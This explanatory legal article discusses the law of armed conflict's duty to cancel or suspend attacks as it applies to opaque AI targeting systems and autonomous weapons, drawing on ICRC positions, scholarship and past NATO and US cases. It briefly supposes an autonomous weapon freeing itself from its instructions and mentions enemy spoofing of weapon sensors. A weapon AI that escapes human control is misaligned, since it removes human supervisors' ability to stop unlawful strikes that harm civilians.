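# Monitoring AI weapon systems in use and the duty to cancel or suspend attacks

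## Attacks, precautions and the AI systems involved

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits how the parties to a war may fight. It requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Armed forces now use software that proposes targets to commanders, and weapons that, once switched on, pick out and strike targets without further human action. Some of these systems behave in ways that their users cannot fully predict or explain, which makes it harder to know when an attack has gone wrong and to stop it in time.

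### The law and its basic terms

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the duty to cancel or suspend attacks. The Protocol is a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions and governs wars between states. More than 160 states had joined it by 2005, but the United States and Israel have not, and it does not cover most civil wars. For many attacks, the duty therefore has to come from customary law.

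Customary law binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. It arises where states behave consistently because they believe the law requires it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose readings of this law carry much weight, spent nearly ten years collecting such practice. *Customary law* (International Review of the Red Cross, 2005), by project leader Jean-Marie Henckaerts, summarises the resulting rules. Rules 15 to 21 follow Article 57 closely. They also apply in civil wars, though Rule 21 only "arguably" does. This is one organisation's reading, and details remain in dispute. At a roundtable recorded by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), a speaker associated with the Israel Defense Forces, giving personal views, accepted that custom demands certain precautions but pointed to disagreement about their exact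 scope and wording.

Under Article 49 of the Protocol, an attack is an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, so a ship's crew that shoots down an incoming missile is carrying out an attack. It is less clear when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, acknowledges that views diverge but holds that each engagement of a person or object is an attack, and that it starts at activation, the point after which the weapon needs no further human action to select and engage a target. On that view, if a munition circles for two hours before it finds a tank, the attack has already lasted two hours, and the duty to cancel applies throughout. If the attack began only when the sensors found a match, the duty might apply for just a few seconds.

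A military objective is an object that, by its nature, location, purpose or use, contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, and a hotel that houses troops qualifies by its use, but only while the troops are there. If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is a military objective, the attacker must presume that it is civilian. Attackers may not target civilians, except while they take a direct part in the fighting. They also may not target soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds have left them defenceless.

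Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A missile that hits an army fuel lorry on an empty road may harm no civilians, but in a crowded market it would kill dozens to destroy the same fuel. Because the rule compares expected harm with anticipated advantage, an attacker answers for what was reasonably foreseeable at the time, including indirect harm such as a hospital losing power.

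Most of the precautions require the attacker to do only what is feasible, meaning what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An aircraft crew with an hour's fuel and no threat nearby can circle a building and count who goes in, but a platoon under mortar fire usually cannot. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Principle of precautions*, an online legal reference, the standard evolves with time and experience, so a check that was not feasible for one generation of officers may be routinely expected of the next.

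### The precautions in the order an attacker meets them

Over every military operation, troop movements included, lies a general duty of constant care to spare civilians. For attacks, Article 57 adds specific steps:

1. **Verify the target.** Those who plan or decide on the attack do everything feasible to check that the objective is military and has no special protection, as a hospital would.
2. **Choose between targets.** If several would give a similar military advantage, the attacker picks the one that endangers civilians least.
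3. **Choose the weapon and the method.** The attacker takes all feasible precautions here to avoid civilian harm, or at least to minimise it.
4. **Weigh the harm.** If the expected civilian harm would be excessive, the attacker does not launch.
5. **Warn.** If the attack may affect the civilian population, the attacker gives effective advance warning, unless circumstances do not permit it.
6. **Cancel or suspend.** If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive, the attacker stops.

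The duty to cancel is the last step in time, although the treaty text lists it before the warning. It exists because the information behind the earlier steps goes out of date, for example when a bus turns into the street or the soldiers leave the hotel. The ICRC therefore holds that attackers must keep collecting information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, and that instructions given in advance are not enough on their own.

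An autonomous weapon makes this last step more important. Its user does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where, and so has to verify and weigh in advance every strike the weapon might make over its whole area and period of operation. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings. The longer the weapon operates, the more of the user's assessment will be out of date by the time it strikes.

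### Who can stop the attack, and until when

With a remotely operated weapon, such as an armed drone that a crew flies over a radio link, a person chooses the target and fires. Before firing, the crew can stop the attack simply by not firing. After that, whether they can stop it depends on the munition. A crew can steer some guided missiles away from the target in flight, but nobody can recall an unguided bomb. The weapon's latest abort time is the last moment when a command can still halt or divert it.

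A person activates an autonomous weapon, which then compares its sensor data with a target profile, a generalised description such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle, and strikes when the two match. The ICRC counts mines among these weapons, along with some loitering munitions (which circle over an area until they find a target), the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles, and active protection systems on vehicles. A weapon does not need AI to work this way. The US definition, as given in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also covers systems that an operator can supervise and override, provided they can engage targets without further input.

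A supervisor can stop an autonomous weapon up to its latest abort time, but the strike goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing, whereas a drone crew has to act to fire. The supervisor can intervene only while the communications link works and there is time to react. Without a supervisor, or beyond the range of the link, nobody can stop the weapon after activation. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point to this as the case in which there may be nobody able to halt a mistaken engagement once it has begun.

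The only safeguards left then are those the engineers built in, such as a time limit, a boundary or a self-destruct mechanism. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires a system that cannot complete its engagement within the intended time and area to end it or get further input from the operator. Such limits address a weapon that leaves its area or exceeds its time, but they don't protect a school bus that drives into the permitted area at the permitted time.

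A decision-support system is software that analyses data and advises people on targets or attacks. It applies no force itself, and a human being decides what to do with the advice. That person can reject a recommendation until they approve it. After that, the latest time to abort depends on the weapon that carries out the strike. In an example from Wood and Rebera, an opaque recognition program flags an unarmed person as a threat, but a member of the security services looks at the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. If the same program were inside an autonomous weapon, the same error could lead to a strike. The human check depends on the person's willingness to look, and the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, a 2026 explainer on military AI, lists human over-reliance on such outputs among the main risks.

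According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writers routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. This is partly because the same weapon can have several modes. Anyone judging an attack afterwards therefore needs to know which mode was on as well as which weapon was used.

### Opacity

A system is opaque when its users cannot tell how it reaches its outputs or predict them from its inputs. Wood and Rebera distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when someone with enough skill and time could understand it, but the people using it cannot. It may have too many internal connections to examine, or its makers may retrain it every few weeks, so that each version is obsolete before anyone has finished studying it. A system is opaque in principle when no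 one, including its developers, can understand it. Wood and Rebera argue that nearly every system that learns from large datasets is opaque in both ways.

The ICRC notes that air-defence systems generally run on simple, rule-based software. If the rule is to fire at anything that approaches the ship above a certain speed, an officer can read it, see that a fast civilian jet might satisfy it, and plan accordingly. A learned target recogniser has no written rule for what counts as a tank. Engineers show it many labelled images or radar returns and adjust its internal numbers until it sorts them correctly. In use, it converts any sensor input into a score, even when the scene is unlike anything in its training data. A wrong answer therefore looks just like a right one, because no part has broken, no error message appears, and the score may well be high. Since users may not know which mistakes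 are possible, they may not know which places or conditions to keep the system away from.

How much opacity the law tolerates is contested. In the ICRC's view, a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is indiscriminate by nature, and using it amounts to firing blind. Read strictly and combined with Wood and Rebera's claim about learned systems, this view would rule out nearly every autonomous weapon that uses a large neural network for targeting. Wood and Rebera think that trained people of good judgement can use opaque systems responsibly if they know enough about how the systems function. There is some middle ground between these positions, because a system's behaviour can be well known even when its inner workings are not. For example, testers may establish that a recogniser is right 98 times in 100 in open desert without knowing why. The ICRC's proposed treaty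 ban covers weapons whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, which leaves open how much is sufficient. The duty to cancel matters most for weapons in this middle ground, which are predictable enough for a commander to use lawfully but can still behave unexpectedly.

### Kinds of unexpected behaviour

Unexpected behaviour is anything a system does that its users did not foresee when they approved the attack, whether or not anything is broken. For example, a loitering munition sent against armoured troop carriers might turn towards something nobody meant it to hit.

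The system may have malfunctioned, for example because of a cracked lens or a coding error. A 2012 US directive quoted by the Federation of American Scientists also lists human error, degraded communications and enemy cyber attack as causes of failure. Or every part may be working, but in conditions that the training data did not cover. For example, a system trained only on summer images might, after snowfall, classify a farm machine under a white tarpaulin as a troop carrier. The ICRC mentions darkness and weather among the factors that can change how sensors and algorithms perform.

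Enemy deception can produce the same picture on the operator's screen. Opponents can feed a weapon false position signals, build decoys or tamper with data, and they have good reason to repeat any method that works. The ICRC believes such factors make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

Finally, the munition may work exactly as its makers specified and still endanger civilians. It may correctly identify a troop carrier that is parked against the wall of a crowded clinic. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, which then encounters similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The units of a swarm can also each follow their instructions and together produce behaviour that nobody planned.

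The right fix depends on the cause. A technician can replace a lens, but snow requires keeping the munition out of it or retraining the recogniser, and the clinic requires a better plan. The cause matters much less for the duty to cancel, which depends on the target and the expected harm. The duty can therefore arise when a weapon is working perfectly, and may not arise when a faulty one is still heading for a lawful target in an empty field.

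### Present practice and the pressure on it

So far, armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons where surprises of this kind do the least damage. According to the ICRC, the usual targets are missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships, which are all military by nature. Most of the weapons operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all are supervised in real time by a human operator who can intervene. The ICRC's earlier explainer, *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, describes the same pattern, with operators able to switch the weapon off if something unexpected happens. Mines are the main exception, and anti-personnel mines have done so much harm that most states have banned them.

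This is a broad description, not a count. The position paper gives no figures, and the one source that it cites on supervision is a think-tank working paper from February 2015, which cannot speak for the drone warfare of the past few years. It also sets out four trends that could loosen the present limits:

- the rapid integration of AI into targeting;
- the development of swarms;
- greater autonomy in weapons generally;
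- a wider range of targets and situations, including offensive weapons such as loitering munitions.

*World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026) quotes Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, as saying in August 2026 that armed forces already use these weapons "in broader environments". Experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people, and states were due to decide that November whether to open treaty negotiations. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 without public disclosure, that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These statements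 can both be true, because the passage on monitoring comes from a chapter about the future. If practice follows the doctrine, however, people will more often have to intervene in attacks that AI has initiated than initiate attacks themselves.

### One attack, and months of service

People monitor AI weapon systems on two time scales. During an attack, over seconds or hours, a supervisor watches one weapon and its surroundings and must decide whether to let the strike go ahead. Over months of service, other people, including engineers, commanders and lawyers, review many attacks and decide whether the system should stay in use.

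Each group can see things that the other cannot. A supervisor who watches a munition veer towards a tractor can abort it, but cannot tell whether the error is isolated or recurring. Records from fifty sorties might show which it is, but someone still has to watch each attack to stop a mistaken strike in time. Munitions that run the same version of a recogniser share its weaknesses, so one supervisor's abort is evidence about all of them.

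Retraining makes it harder to judge an AI weapon system by its record over time, because the new version may lack the old fault but have another, and it has no record yet. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review whether they can lawfully use a new weapon. The ICRC reads this obligation as continuing, so that a state must review an autonomous weapon again if its functioning changes in a way that affects how it selects or engages targets, for example through machine learning.

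## What the duty to cancel or suspend requires

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Other rules already forbid such attacks, so the provision can look redundant, as Quéguiner (2006) concedes in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*. Quéguiner, an ICRC legal adviser writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is still useful because the people who plan a modern attack are often not the people who carry it out. A plan may be lawful when a headquarters approves it but unlawful by the time a crew reaches the target, and the provision makes clear that the crew may not then simply continue.

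### The three triggers

An objective may turn out not to be military because someone misidentified it at the start, as when an analyst takes a bus depot for an army motor pool. The facts may also have changed, as when soldiers have left a hotel they were using. The wording of the duty covers both cases because it depends on what the objective is now, not on why the attacker was wrong.

Certain objects have special protection on top of ordinary civilian immunity, including hospitals, important cultural property, and works such as dams, whose destruction would release dangerous forces. Most of these are not military objectives, but they can be. Under Article 56 of the Protocol, an attacker generally may not strike a dam, even one that is a military objective, if the flood could cause severe losses among civilians. Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* lists a customary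 rule that a medical unit loses its protection if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. A red cross on a roof is therefore a reason to stop the attack and find out more, but it does not always settle whether the attack may resume.

The proportionality trigger requires the attacker to reweigh expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage, not to stop whenever an unexpected civilian appears. Either may have changed. The expected harm may have risen because fifty people have gathered beside a fuel depot. Or the advantage may have fallen because another unit destroyed the depot ten minutes ago, a change that a supervisor watching only for civilians will miss. A second strike would then gain almost nothing, so even modest civilian harm would be excessive.

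This list is shorter than the list of things to verify before an attack. Planners must also check that no other provision of the Protocol prohibits the attack, but the duty to cancel includes no such general requirement. A soldier who raises his hands in surrender, for instance, does not clearly fit any of the three triggers. The gap matters little in practice, because someone who knows that an attack is unlawful and carries on has broken the underlying prohibition, even if Article 57 does not list the case. *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare* (Sassòli and Quintin, 2014) describes the duty to cancel as an inevitable consequence of the underlying prohibitions.

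### When unlawfulness "becomes apparent"

In Sassòli and Quintin's view, the duty to cancel or suspend arises only when the attacker becomes fully aware, during the attack, that it is unlawful. An attacker who should have realised this but didn't has instead breached the duty to verify the target.

They support this reading with an exchange from the conference that negotiated the Protocol between 1974 and 1977. Brazil wanted to replace "if it becomes apparent" with "if they perceive", and was told that "apparent" and "evident" were equivalents. Brazil later said it understood the word to mean "becoming aware" and "realizing". This is reasonable evidence that at least some delegates were thinking of what the attacker actually knows. It isn't conclusive, because one delegation's understanding does not bind the others, and "evident" could also mean evident to any competent person in the attacker's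 position.

Quéguiner's examples suggest a lower threshold. In one, from the Australian military manual, an aircrew ordered to destroy a command centre arrives and sees that the building displays a protective emblem. The crew must hold off, report what it has seen and ask its superiors to confirm the nature of the target. If no confirmation comes, it may not attack, even though it has only a serious reason for doubt and does not know that the target is protected.

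The crew should usually do the same thing under both readings. The duty to verify and the presumption of civilian character in case of doubt continue to apply, so a crew in real doubt should not fire. The readings differ over which rule the crew breaks if it fires anyway, which can matter to an investigator who has to establish what the crew knew. Neither reading settles whether someone who never looked can claim that nothing was apparent.

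Commentators also disagree about how much doubt is enough. The ICRC's 1987 Commentary on the Protocol, which Sassòli and Quintin quote, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to seek more information even if the doubt is slight. Several authors they cite consider this too strict. Taken literally, it would delay a large share of air attacks, because an image rarely removes every doubt. But the critics object to the rule for slight doubt, and a protective emblem on the roof raises more than slight doubt.

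### Pausing an attack and ending it

The Protocol does not define "cancelled" or "suspended", or specify which a given situation requires. In ordinary usage, an attacker who suspends an attack may resume it, while one who cancels it abandons it. Past practice suggests that a pause is enough while the facts are unclear or the obstacle is temporary, as long as nothing continues to cause harm.

NATO both suspended and cancelled attacks on 14 April 1999, during its air campaign against the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. Its aircraft had already attacked a convoy several times because planners believed it was military. The planners then began to doubt this, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. As Quéguiner recounts, they suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent in a slower, more stable aircraft for a closer look. When reports came back that the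 convoy contained both military and civilian vehicles, NATO cancelled all attacks and withdrew its aircraft.

A pause was the right response while nobody knew what the convoy was, and it allowed time for a better sensor to arrive. Once civilian cars had been identified, waiting longer would have served no purpose. According to a Human Rights Watch report quoted by Sassòli and Quintin, new guidance later barred NATO pilots from attacking military vehicles mixed in with civilian ones. The law does not prohibit all such attacks, since a tank in mixed traffic is still a military objective. But the guidance relieved pilots of a proportionality judgement that they were badly placed to make from the air.

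A temporary obstacle is easier to deal with. Quéguiner imagines a tank driver about to fire at a bridge who notices that a crowd of fleeing civilians has taken shelter beneath it. The driver must at least suspend the attack, either to let the civilians get away or to ask whether the order still stands. The bridge is as lawful a target as before once they leave, but if they can't leave and the harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel the attack.

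A pause is also no use if the weapon cannot delay its strike. At a press briefing on 18 April 1999, NATO described a pilot who noticed a church nearby after starting to attack an enemy radar. The pilot steered the weapon away from the target, and it exploded harmlessly in the woods. Once a munition is in flight, the attacker can only divert it, disable it or let it hit. The pilot ended only that strike, and NATO could still have attacked the radar later with another weapon or from another direction.

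Resuming a suspended attack amounts to a new decision. Quéguiner notes that if time passes between the decision to attack and the attack itself, the attacker must update the information to make sure the target has not changed. Likewise, a crew that has held off for half an hour cannot rely on a check it made before the pause. Some air forces have avoided this difficulty by making withdrawal the default. According to Sassòli and Quintin, aircrews at the beginning of the Second World War and again in Vietnam had instructions to bring their bombs home if they could not positively identify their targets.

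### Whom the duty binds

Article 57(2)(a) places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 57(2)(b) requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended, but doesn't specify who must do it. Quéguiner reports that the 1987 Commentary takes this to mean that the duty applies to planners and commanders, but primarily to those who carry out the attack. Quéguiner agrees, and describes "a special and personal obligation on all members of the armed forces" who learn something during an operation that the planners did not know. A soldier therefore cannot escape responsibility just by saying that he was following orders.

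There is a serious contrary view, at least about proportionality, which Quéguiner takes from a 1982 commentary by Michael Bothe and colleagues. It holds that a large coordinated operation needs discipline and speed, and would fail if every tank driver or pilot stopped to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Drivers and pilots also see too little of the operation to weigh these properly. If planners want to stop an enemy advance by destroying every bridge over a river, the advantage comes only when all the bridges are down. Each pilot might therefore think that the attack on one bridge is disproportionate when the operation as a whole is not. On this view, criminal responsibility in such a situation would lie only with those who gave the orders.

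Quéguiner replies that the duty exists because planners can be mistaken and new information can change the assessment. The tank driver who sees the crowd under the bridge cannot assume that the planners took it into account. Sassòli and Quintin think the critics have misread the rule. It requires the crew only to stop the attack when it becomes apparent to them that it is unlawful, not to carry out their own proportionality assessment.

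The objection does show why the triggers work differently for the people carrying out an attack. A pilot can usually see a red cross on a roof better than headquarters can. But a pilot who sees thirty civilians near a bridge may not know how much destroying it would help the campaign. The sensible course is usually to hold fire, report the civilians and let someone who knows the expected advantage decide. The tank driver's option of asking for confirmation is a way of doing this.

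Two states tried to limit who is bound. Switzerland made a reservation under which Article 57(2) bound only commanders at battalion or group level and above, but withdrew it in 2005. The United Kingdom declared on ratification that the duty to cancel applied only to those with "the authority and the practical possibility" to do so. Its military manual adds that national laws, regulations, instructions or agreed rules for joint operations determine who has the authority. Sassòli and Quintin consider it obvious that the duty binds only people who have a practical possibility of cancelling the attack, but they reject the requirement that those people also have the authority. Anyone who can stop the attack and knows that it is unlawful must do so, whatever their rank.

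Their argument is stronger. If the duty depended on the authority a person has under internal instructions, a state could shrink it by writing narrower instructions. A force could give a drone operator an abort button and a standing order never to press it without a colonel's permission, and an operator who watched children walk up to the target would then have no legal duty to act. The British manual does not seem to limit the duty this much. Another passage, which Sassòli and Quintin quote with approval, gives even those who only carry out orders a responsibility to cancel or suspend an attack that would breach the proportionality rule.

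Air and missile attacks depend on a division of labour, and Sassòli and Quintin accept that each person may trust the others to do their part as long as nothing indicates otherwise. Quéguiner points out that intelligence staff answer for unreliable information, and commanders for bad decisions based on reliable information. Sassòli and Quintin add that planners have to verify more when those executing the attack can verify less. The supervisor of an AI-enabled weapon may see little more than a symbol on a map and can't reasonably be expected to catch errors that only a full video feed would reveal, so the planners have to do more of the checking.

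The rules apply to states and armed groups, which must organise their forces so that people can comply, and criminal law applies to individuals. The weapon has no duties. Sassòli and Quintin warn that if an autonomous weapon freed itself from its instructions, the whole system of accountability would collapse, because that system applies only to humans.

### "Shall" and "everything feasible"

Under the treaty, an attack "shall" be cancelled or suspended once a trigger is apparent. The customary version, Rule 19 in Henckaerts's list, is less strict and requires each party to "do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack". It also omits special protection as a separate trigger, although other rules in the list protect hospitals and medical transports directly.

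Sassòli and Quintin accept that the treaty rule has to take a missile's design into account. This brings it very close to the customary rule, even for weapons that can't be recalled, where the difference might seem to matter most. Sassòli and Quintin give the example of certain Tomahawk cruise missiles, which may take around 100 minutes to reach their targets. Suppose a school sports day begins beside the target in minute 40. If the missile's design allows the crew to abort or divert it, they must do so under either wording. If it does not, they can't be required to, even though the treaty uses the word "shall".

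The wording matters more when stopping an attack is possible but has military drawbacks. Aborting may force an aircraft to make a second pass over air defences, or let an enemy commander escape. These drawbacks don't excuse continuing under a rule that says an attack "shall" be cancelled or suspended, but if the rule requires only "everything feasible", an attacker could argue that stopping was not practicable in the circumstances. The ICRC's summary of the law lists the importance of the target and the urgency of destroying it among the considerations that may influence what is feasible.

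That argument has a limit, however, because customary law also prohibits attacks on civilians and disproportionate attacks, and neither prohibition contains the word "feasible". If an attacker knows that the target is a school and lets the strike go ahead because stopping it would be inconvenient, the attacker has attacked a school. The better view is that feasibility determines how much effort an attacker must put into stopping an attack, but doesn't permit the attacker to continue one that they know is unlawful and could stop.

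On this reading, Rule 19 can be quite demanding. "Everything feasible" includes trying the backup radio when the main link fails, calling another aircraft that can reach the crew, and looking for the least harmful place to send a diverted missile. The pilot in 1999 had woods nearby, but a pilot over a city might find every alternative point of impact worse than the original. In that case, a duty limited to what is feasible is more useful than an unqualified duty to cancel or suspend.

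If a weapon cannot be stopped, the legal question is whether the attacker should have chosen it. An attacker must take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods of attack. Quéguiner concludes that states do not have to buy the most precise weapons on the market, but must use them if they already have them and using them is practically possible. The same reasoning seems to apply to weapons that can be recalled. If a commander has a weapon that can be recalled and one that cannot, and civilians may well arrive during the flight, it is hard to see how choosing the one that cannot be recalled would count as taking all feasible precautions.

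### States outside the Protocol

In 2014, the United States, Israel, Turkey and Iran were still not parties to the Protocol. There is fairly good evidence that customary international law binds such states to the same duty. According to Sassòli and Quintin, a 1976 US Air Force pamphlet reproduced the exact wording of Article 57(2)(b) a year before states adopted the Protocol. Several states, including the United States, have since included the duty in their military manuals.

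The duty also appears as Rule 35 of a non-binding 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, which experts drew up under a Harvard University programme. Sassòli was one of the experts, and he and Quintin complain that the manual's rules protecting civilians on the ground represent only the least that everyone could agree on. This makes the duty's inclusion stronger evidence of agreement, because experts from countries with major air forces had an important role in the drafting. According to the manual's commentary, the rules on precautions also apply in civil wars.

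The United States' response to its bombing of a hospital during the 1983 invasion of Grenada is further but weaker evidence. It said that its pilots could not have identified the building as a hospital. Sassòli and Quintin read this as an implicit admission that the pilots would have had to stop if they had known. That may be right, but a government can dispute the facts without accepting that the law would have required its pilots to stop.

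The United States does not accept every part of Article 57. By some accounts, it has denied that the rule on choosing the least harmful of several similar targets is customary law. For US forces, the text to consult is the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, which the U.S. Army, in its field manual on land warfare, calls the department's authoritative statement on the law of war. The department has revised the manual more than once since June 2015, so anyone judging a US attack needs the edition in force that day. The manual is one government's view of the law, and an international court would not have to follow it.

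### Judging by the information available at the time

As with the proportionality rule, whether a commander's decision is lawful under this duty depends on the information reasonably available at the time, even if the outcome turns out to be terrible. The United Kingdom said this in a declaration when it ratified the Protocol. Quéguiner likewise stresses that the duty to verify does not guarantee a result, and quotes the scholar Yoram Dinstein, who calls it an obligation of due diligence and good faith.

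The "reasonably available" standard still constrains the attacker, because it covers information the attacker could have obtained. According to Quéguiner, the parties need not own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but they must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to them. More is therefore expected of a well-equipped force. Sassòli and Quintin argue that drones have raised this expectation, since a drone can watch a target for hours without putting its operator at risk.

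The standard also depends on timing. Planners are judged by what they could know when they approved the attack, and a supervisor by the information available at each moment until the weapon can no longer be stopped. Stopping an attack promptly does not excuse an earlier failure. Quéguiner argues that the NATO planners in the April 1999 convoy case acted properly when they suspended the operation, but could still be liable for what came before, because they should have had their doubts before the first wave of attacks.

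The duty is harder to meet when there is little time. Quéguiner describes "emerging targets", which appear suddenly and must be struck very quickly or not at all. The attacker then has to rely on an accelerated analysis based on criteria fixed in advance. According to a Human Rights Watch report he cites on the 2003 war in Iraq, estimates of civilian harm usually worked rather well for pre-planned targets, but there was often no time to make sufficiently precise estimates for emerging ones. Quéguiner insists that even the accelerated procedure must leave room for precautions.

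A good overall record does not show whether a particular attack should have been stopped. A committee that reviewed the 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) reasoned, in a passage quoted by Sassòli and Quintin, that if precautions have worked adequately in a very high percentage of cases, a small number of failures does not necessarily show that they are generally inadequate. A military could fairly use the same argument to defend its decision to field a target recogniser with a low error rate, but the argument would not excuse a supervisor who failed to stop an attack when they could see that the target was a tractor. Sassòli and Quintin add that a good overall record does not relieve the attacker of the obligation to review its procedures and learn from its mistakes.

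### Two attacks without AI

In April 1999 a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia with guided munitions. A passenger train came onto the bridge while the first munition was in flight. The crew had only seconds to notice the train and react, and the munition hit it. The crew then launched a second munition at the bridge, which also struck the train. The committee advising the ICTY prosecutor accepted that the bridge was a military objective and that the crew had not set out to hit the train. It was divided over whether the second launch had been reckless, but agreed that the prosecutor should not open an investigation.

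The duty to cancel raises different questions for the two launches. The target of the first launch was lawful, and only excessive harm could have triggered the duty. That harm became apparent just before impact, if at all. Whether the crew broke the duty depends on whether a person could realistically have recognised a train and diverted the weapon in the time left.

The second launch is much harder to defend. By then the crew had reason to know that a train was on the bridge, and it still had complete control over the next weapon because it had not yet launched it. This closely resembles Quéguiner's example of the tank driver and the crowd under the bridge, in which the driver must at least suspend the attack. Bridges don't move, so a delay would normally have made little difference, unless urgent military traffic was about to cross. The committee's disagreement does not settle whether the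 crew had to suspend the attack, because the committee was considering whether to investigate individuals for crimes, and recklessness was relevant to that decision. As Sassòli and Quintin explain, the rules on precautions govern behaviour and are not criminal provisions. A crew can therefore breach the duty to suspend an attack without committing a war crime.

NATO changed its practice on bridges during the campaign after another attack, a midday strike on a bridge in the town of Varvarin, killed civilians. Human Rights Watch reported that pilots then received orders not to attack bridges in daylight, at weekends, on market days or on holidays. Such an order protects people more reliably than a crew's reflexes, because it prevents launches at the times when most trains and shoppers would be there.

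The failure to stop the attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 was different. The crew of a US gunship fired on a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières after mistaking it for a nearby building that the Taliban were believed to hold. The charity's staff contacted the military during the attack to say the hospital was under fire. The people who received the warning were slow to connect it with the strike, and the firing had ended before they understood the mistake. The US military's investigation found that some of those involved had not complied with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. It did not classify the attack as a war crime because it concluded that nobody had intended to strike a hospital.

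Because the United States is not a party to the Protocol and the conflict was non-international, the customary rule applied. A functioning hospital is among the clearest grounds for stopping an attack, and unlike the crew at Grdelica, the gunship's crew could have ceased fire at any point. The difficulty is whether the hospital's status was "apparent". The crew did not know that the building was a hospital, and the caller who did know could not stop the attack. On Sassòli and Quintin's reading, the crew did not break the duty to cancel while it remained unaware, although it may well have broken the duty to verify before it opened fire.

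But the duty extends beyond the crew. Rule 19 binds "each party to the conflict", and the party had received the warning through its own staff. From then on, doing everything feasible meant getting a ceasefire order to the aircraft before sorting out the details, since a mistaken pause would have done far less harm than continued fire on a hospital. A force can meet that standard only if the person who answers the telephone knows which attacks are under way and can reach the crews directly.

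## Whether the law requires a person who can stop the weapon

Article 57 does not expressly require that a person be able to stop a weapon between launch and impact, and armies lawfully fire artillery shells every day that nobody can recall. The article's drafters had in mind human attackers who chose their own targets. Whether an autonomous weapon needs someone who can stop it therefore depends on how the article's duties apply to a machine that does part of the choosing. Much of the disagreement is about when the attack begins.

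### When the attack begins

Suppose an operator activates an armed drone at noon to strike tanks in a valley. At 12.20 refugees start walking into the valley. At 12.40 the drone's software matches an object to its tank profile, and a minute later the drone fires.

If the attack began at activation, it was already under way at 12.20, and the operator had to stop it if the refugees made the expected harm excessive. If it began when the software selected the object, there was no attack to cancel until 12.40, and the operator then had about a minute to cancel it. If it began when the missile was fired, the duty covered only the missile's flight and had practical effect only if the operator could steer the missile away.

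Even if the attack starts later than activation, the refugees would still have some protection at 12.20, because the duty of constant care covers the whole operation and nobody may launch an attack that they expect to cause excessive harm. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, also applies the duty to cancel to attacks that are planned but not yet launched. But it is unclear what remains to be launched at 12.20, since the drone's operator last acted at noon. If that act was the launch, a duty that ends at launch was over before the refugees arrived. Treating activation as the start of the attack avoids this problem, because the duty to cancel then lasts as long as the weapon can strike.

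The ICRC gives two reasons for choosing activation. One is that humans must make the legal assessments, and with an autonomous weapon they can only make them beforehand. This assumes that a machine may never make them, which critics dispute. The other is an analogy with mines. Under a 1996 protocol, several rules that normally govern attacks apply as soon as a soldier lays a mine. That is the better argument, since it would be strange if the law didn't apply to a mine until someone stepped on it. But the protocol is a special agreement about mines, so it doesn't settle the matter for other weapons.

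The ICRC counts each engagement as a separate attack, so an operator whose first missile hits a tractor may still have two attacks in progress and must consider whether to cancel them. The operator must also justify each attack separately, and can't weigh the value of three tanks against the civilian harm around one of them unless the strikes are part of a larger attack. The ICRC gives the example of a group of loitering weapons sent against enemy radars as part of an attack on the enemy's air-defence system. The operator may then judge each strike by what it adds to the larger attack.

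### The ICRC's case for a person who can intervene

The user has to confirm that every possible strike is lawful before activating the weapon, so the ICRC accepts only targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same until the strike. A tank will still be a military object in three hours, but a bus that the army has borrowed may be back in civilian use by then, and a soldier can surrender within seconds. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that limits these weapons to targets that are military by nature and bans weapons that target people.

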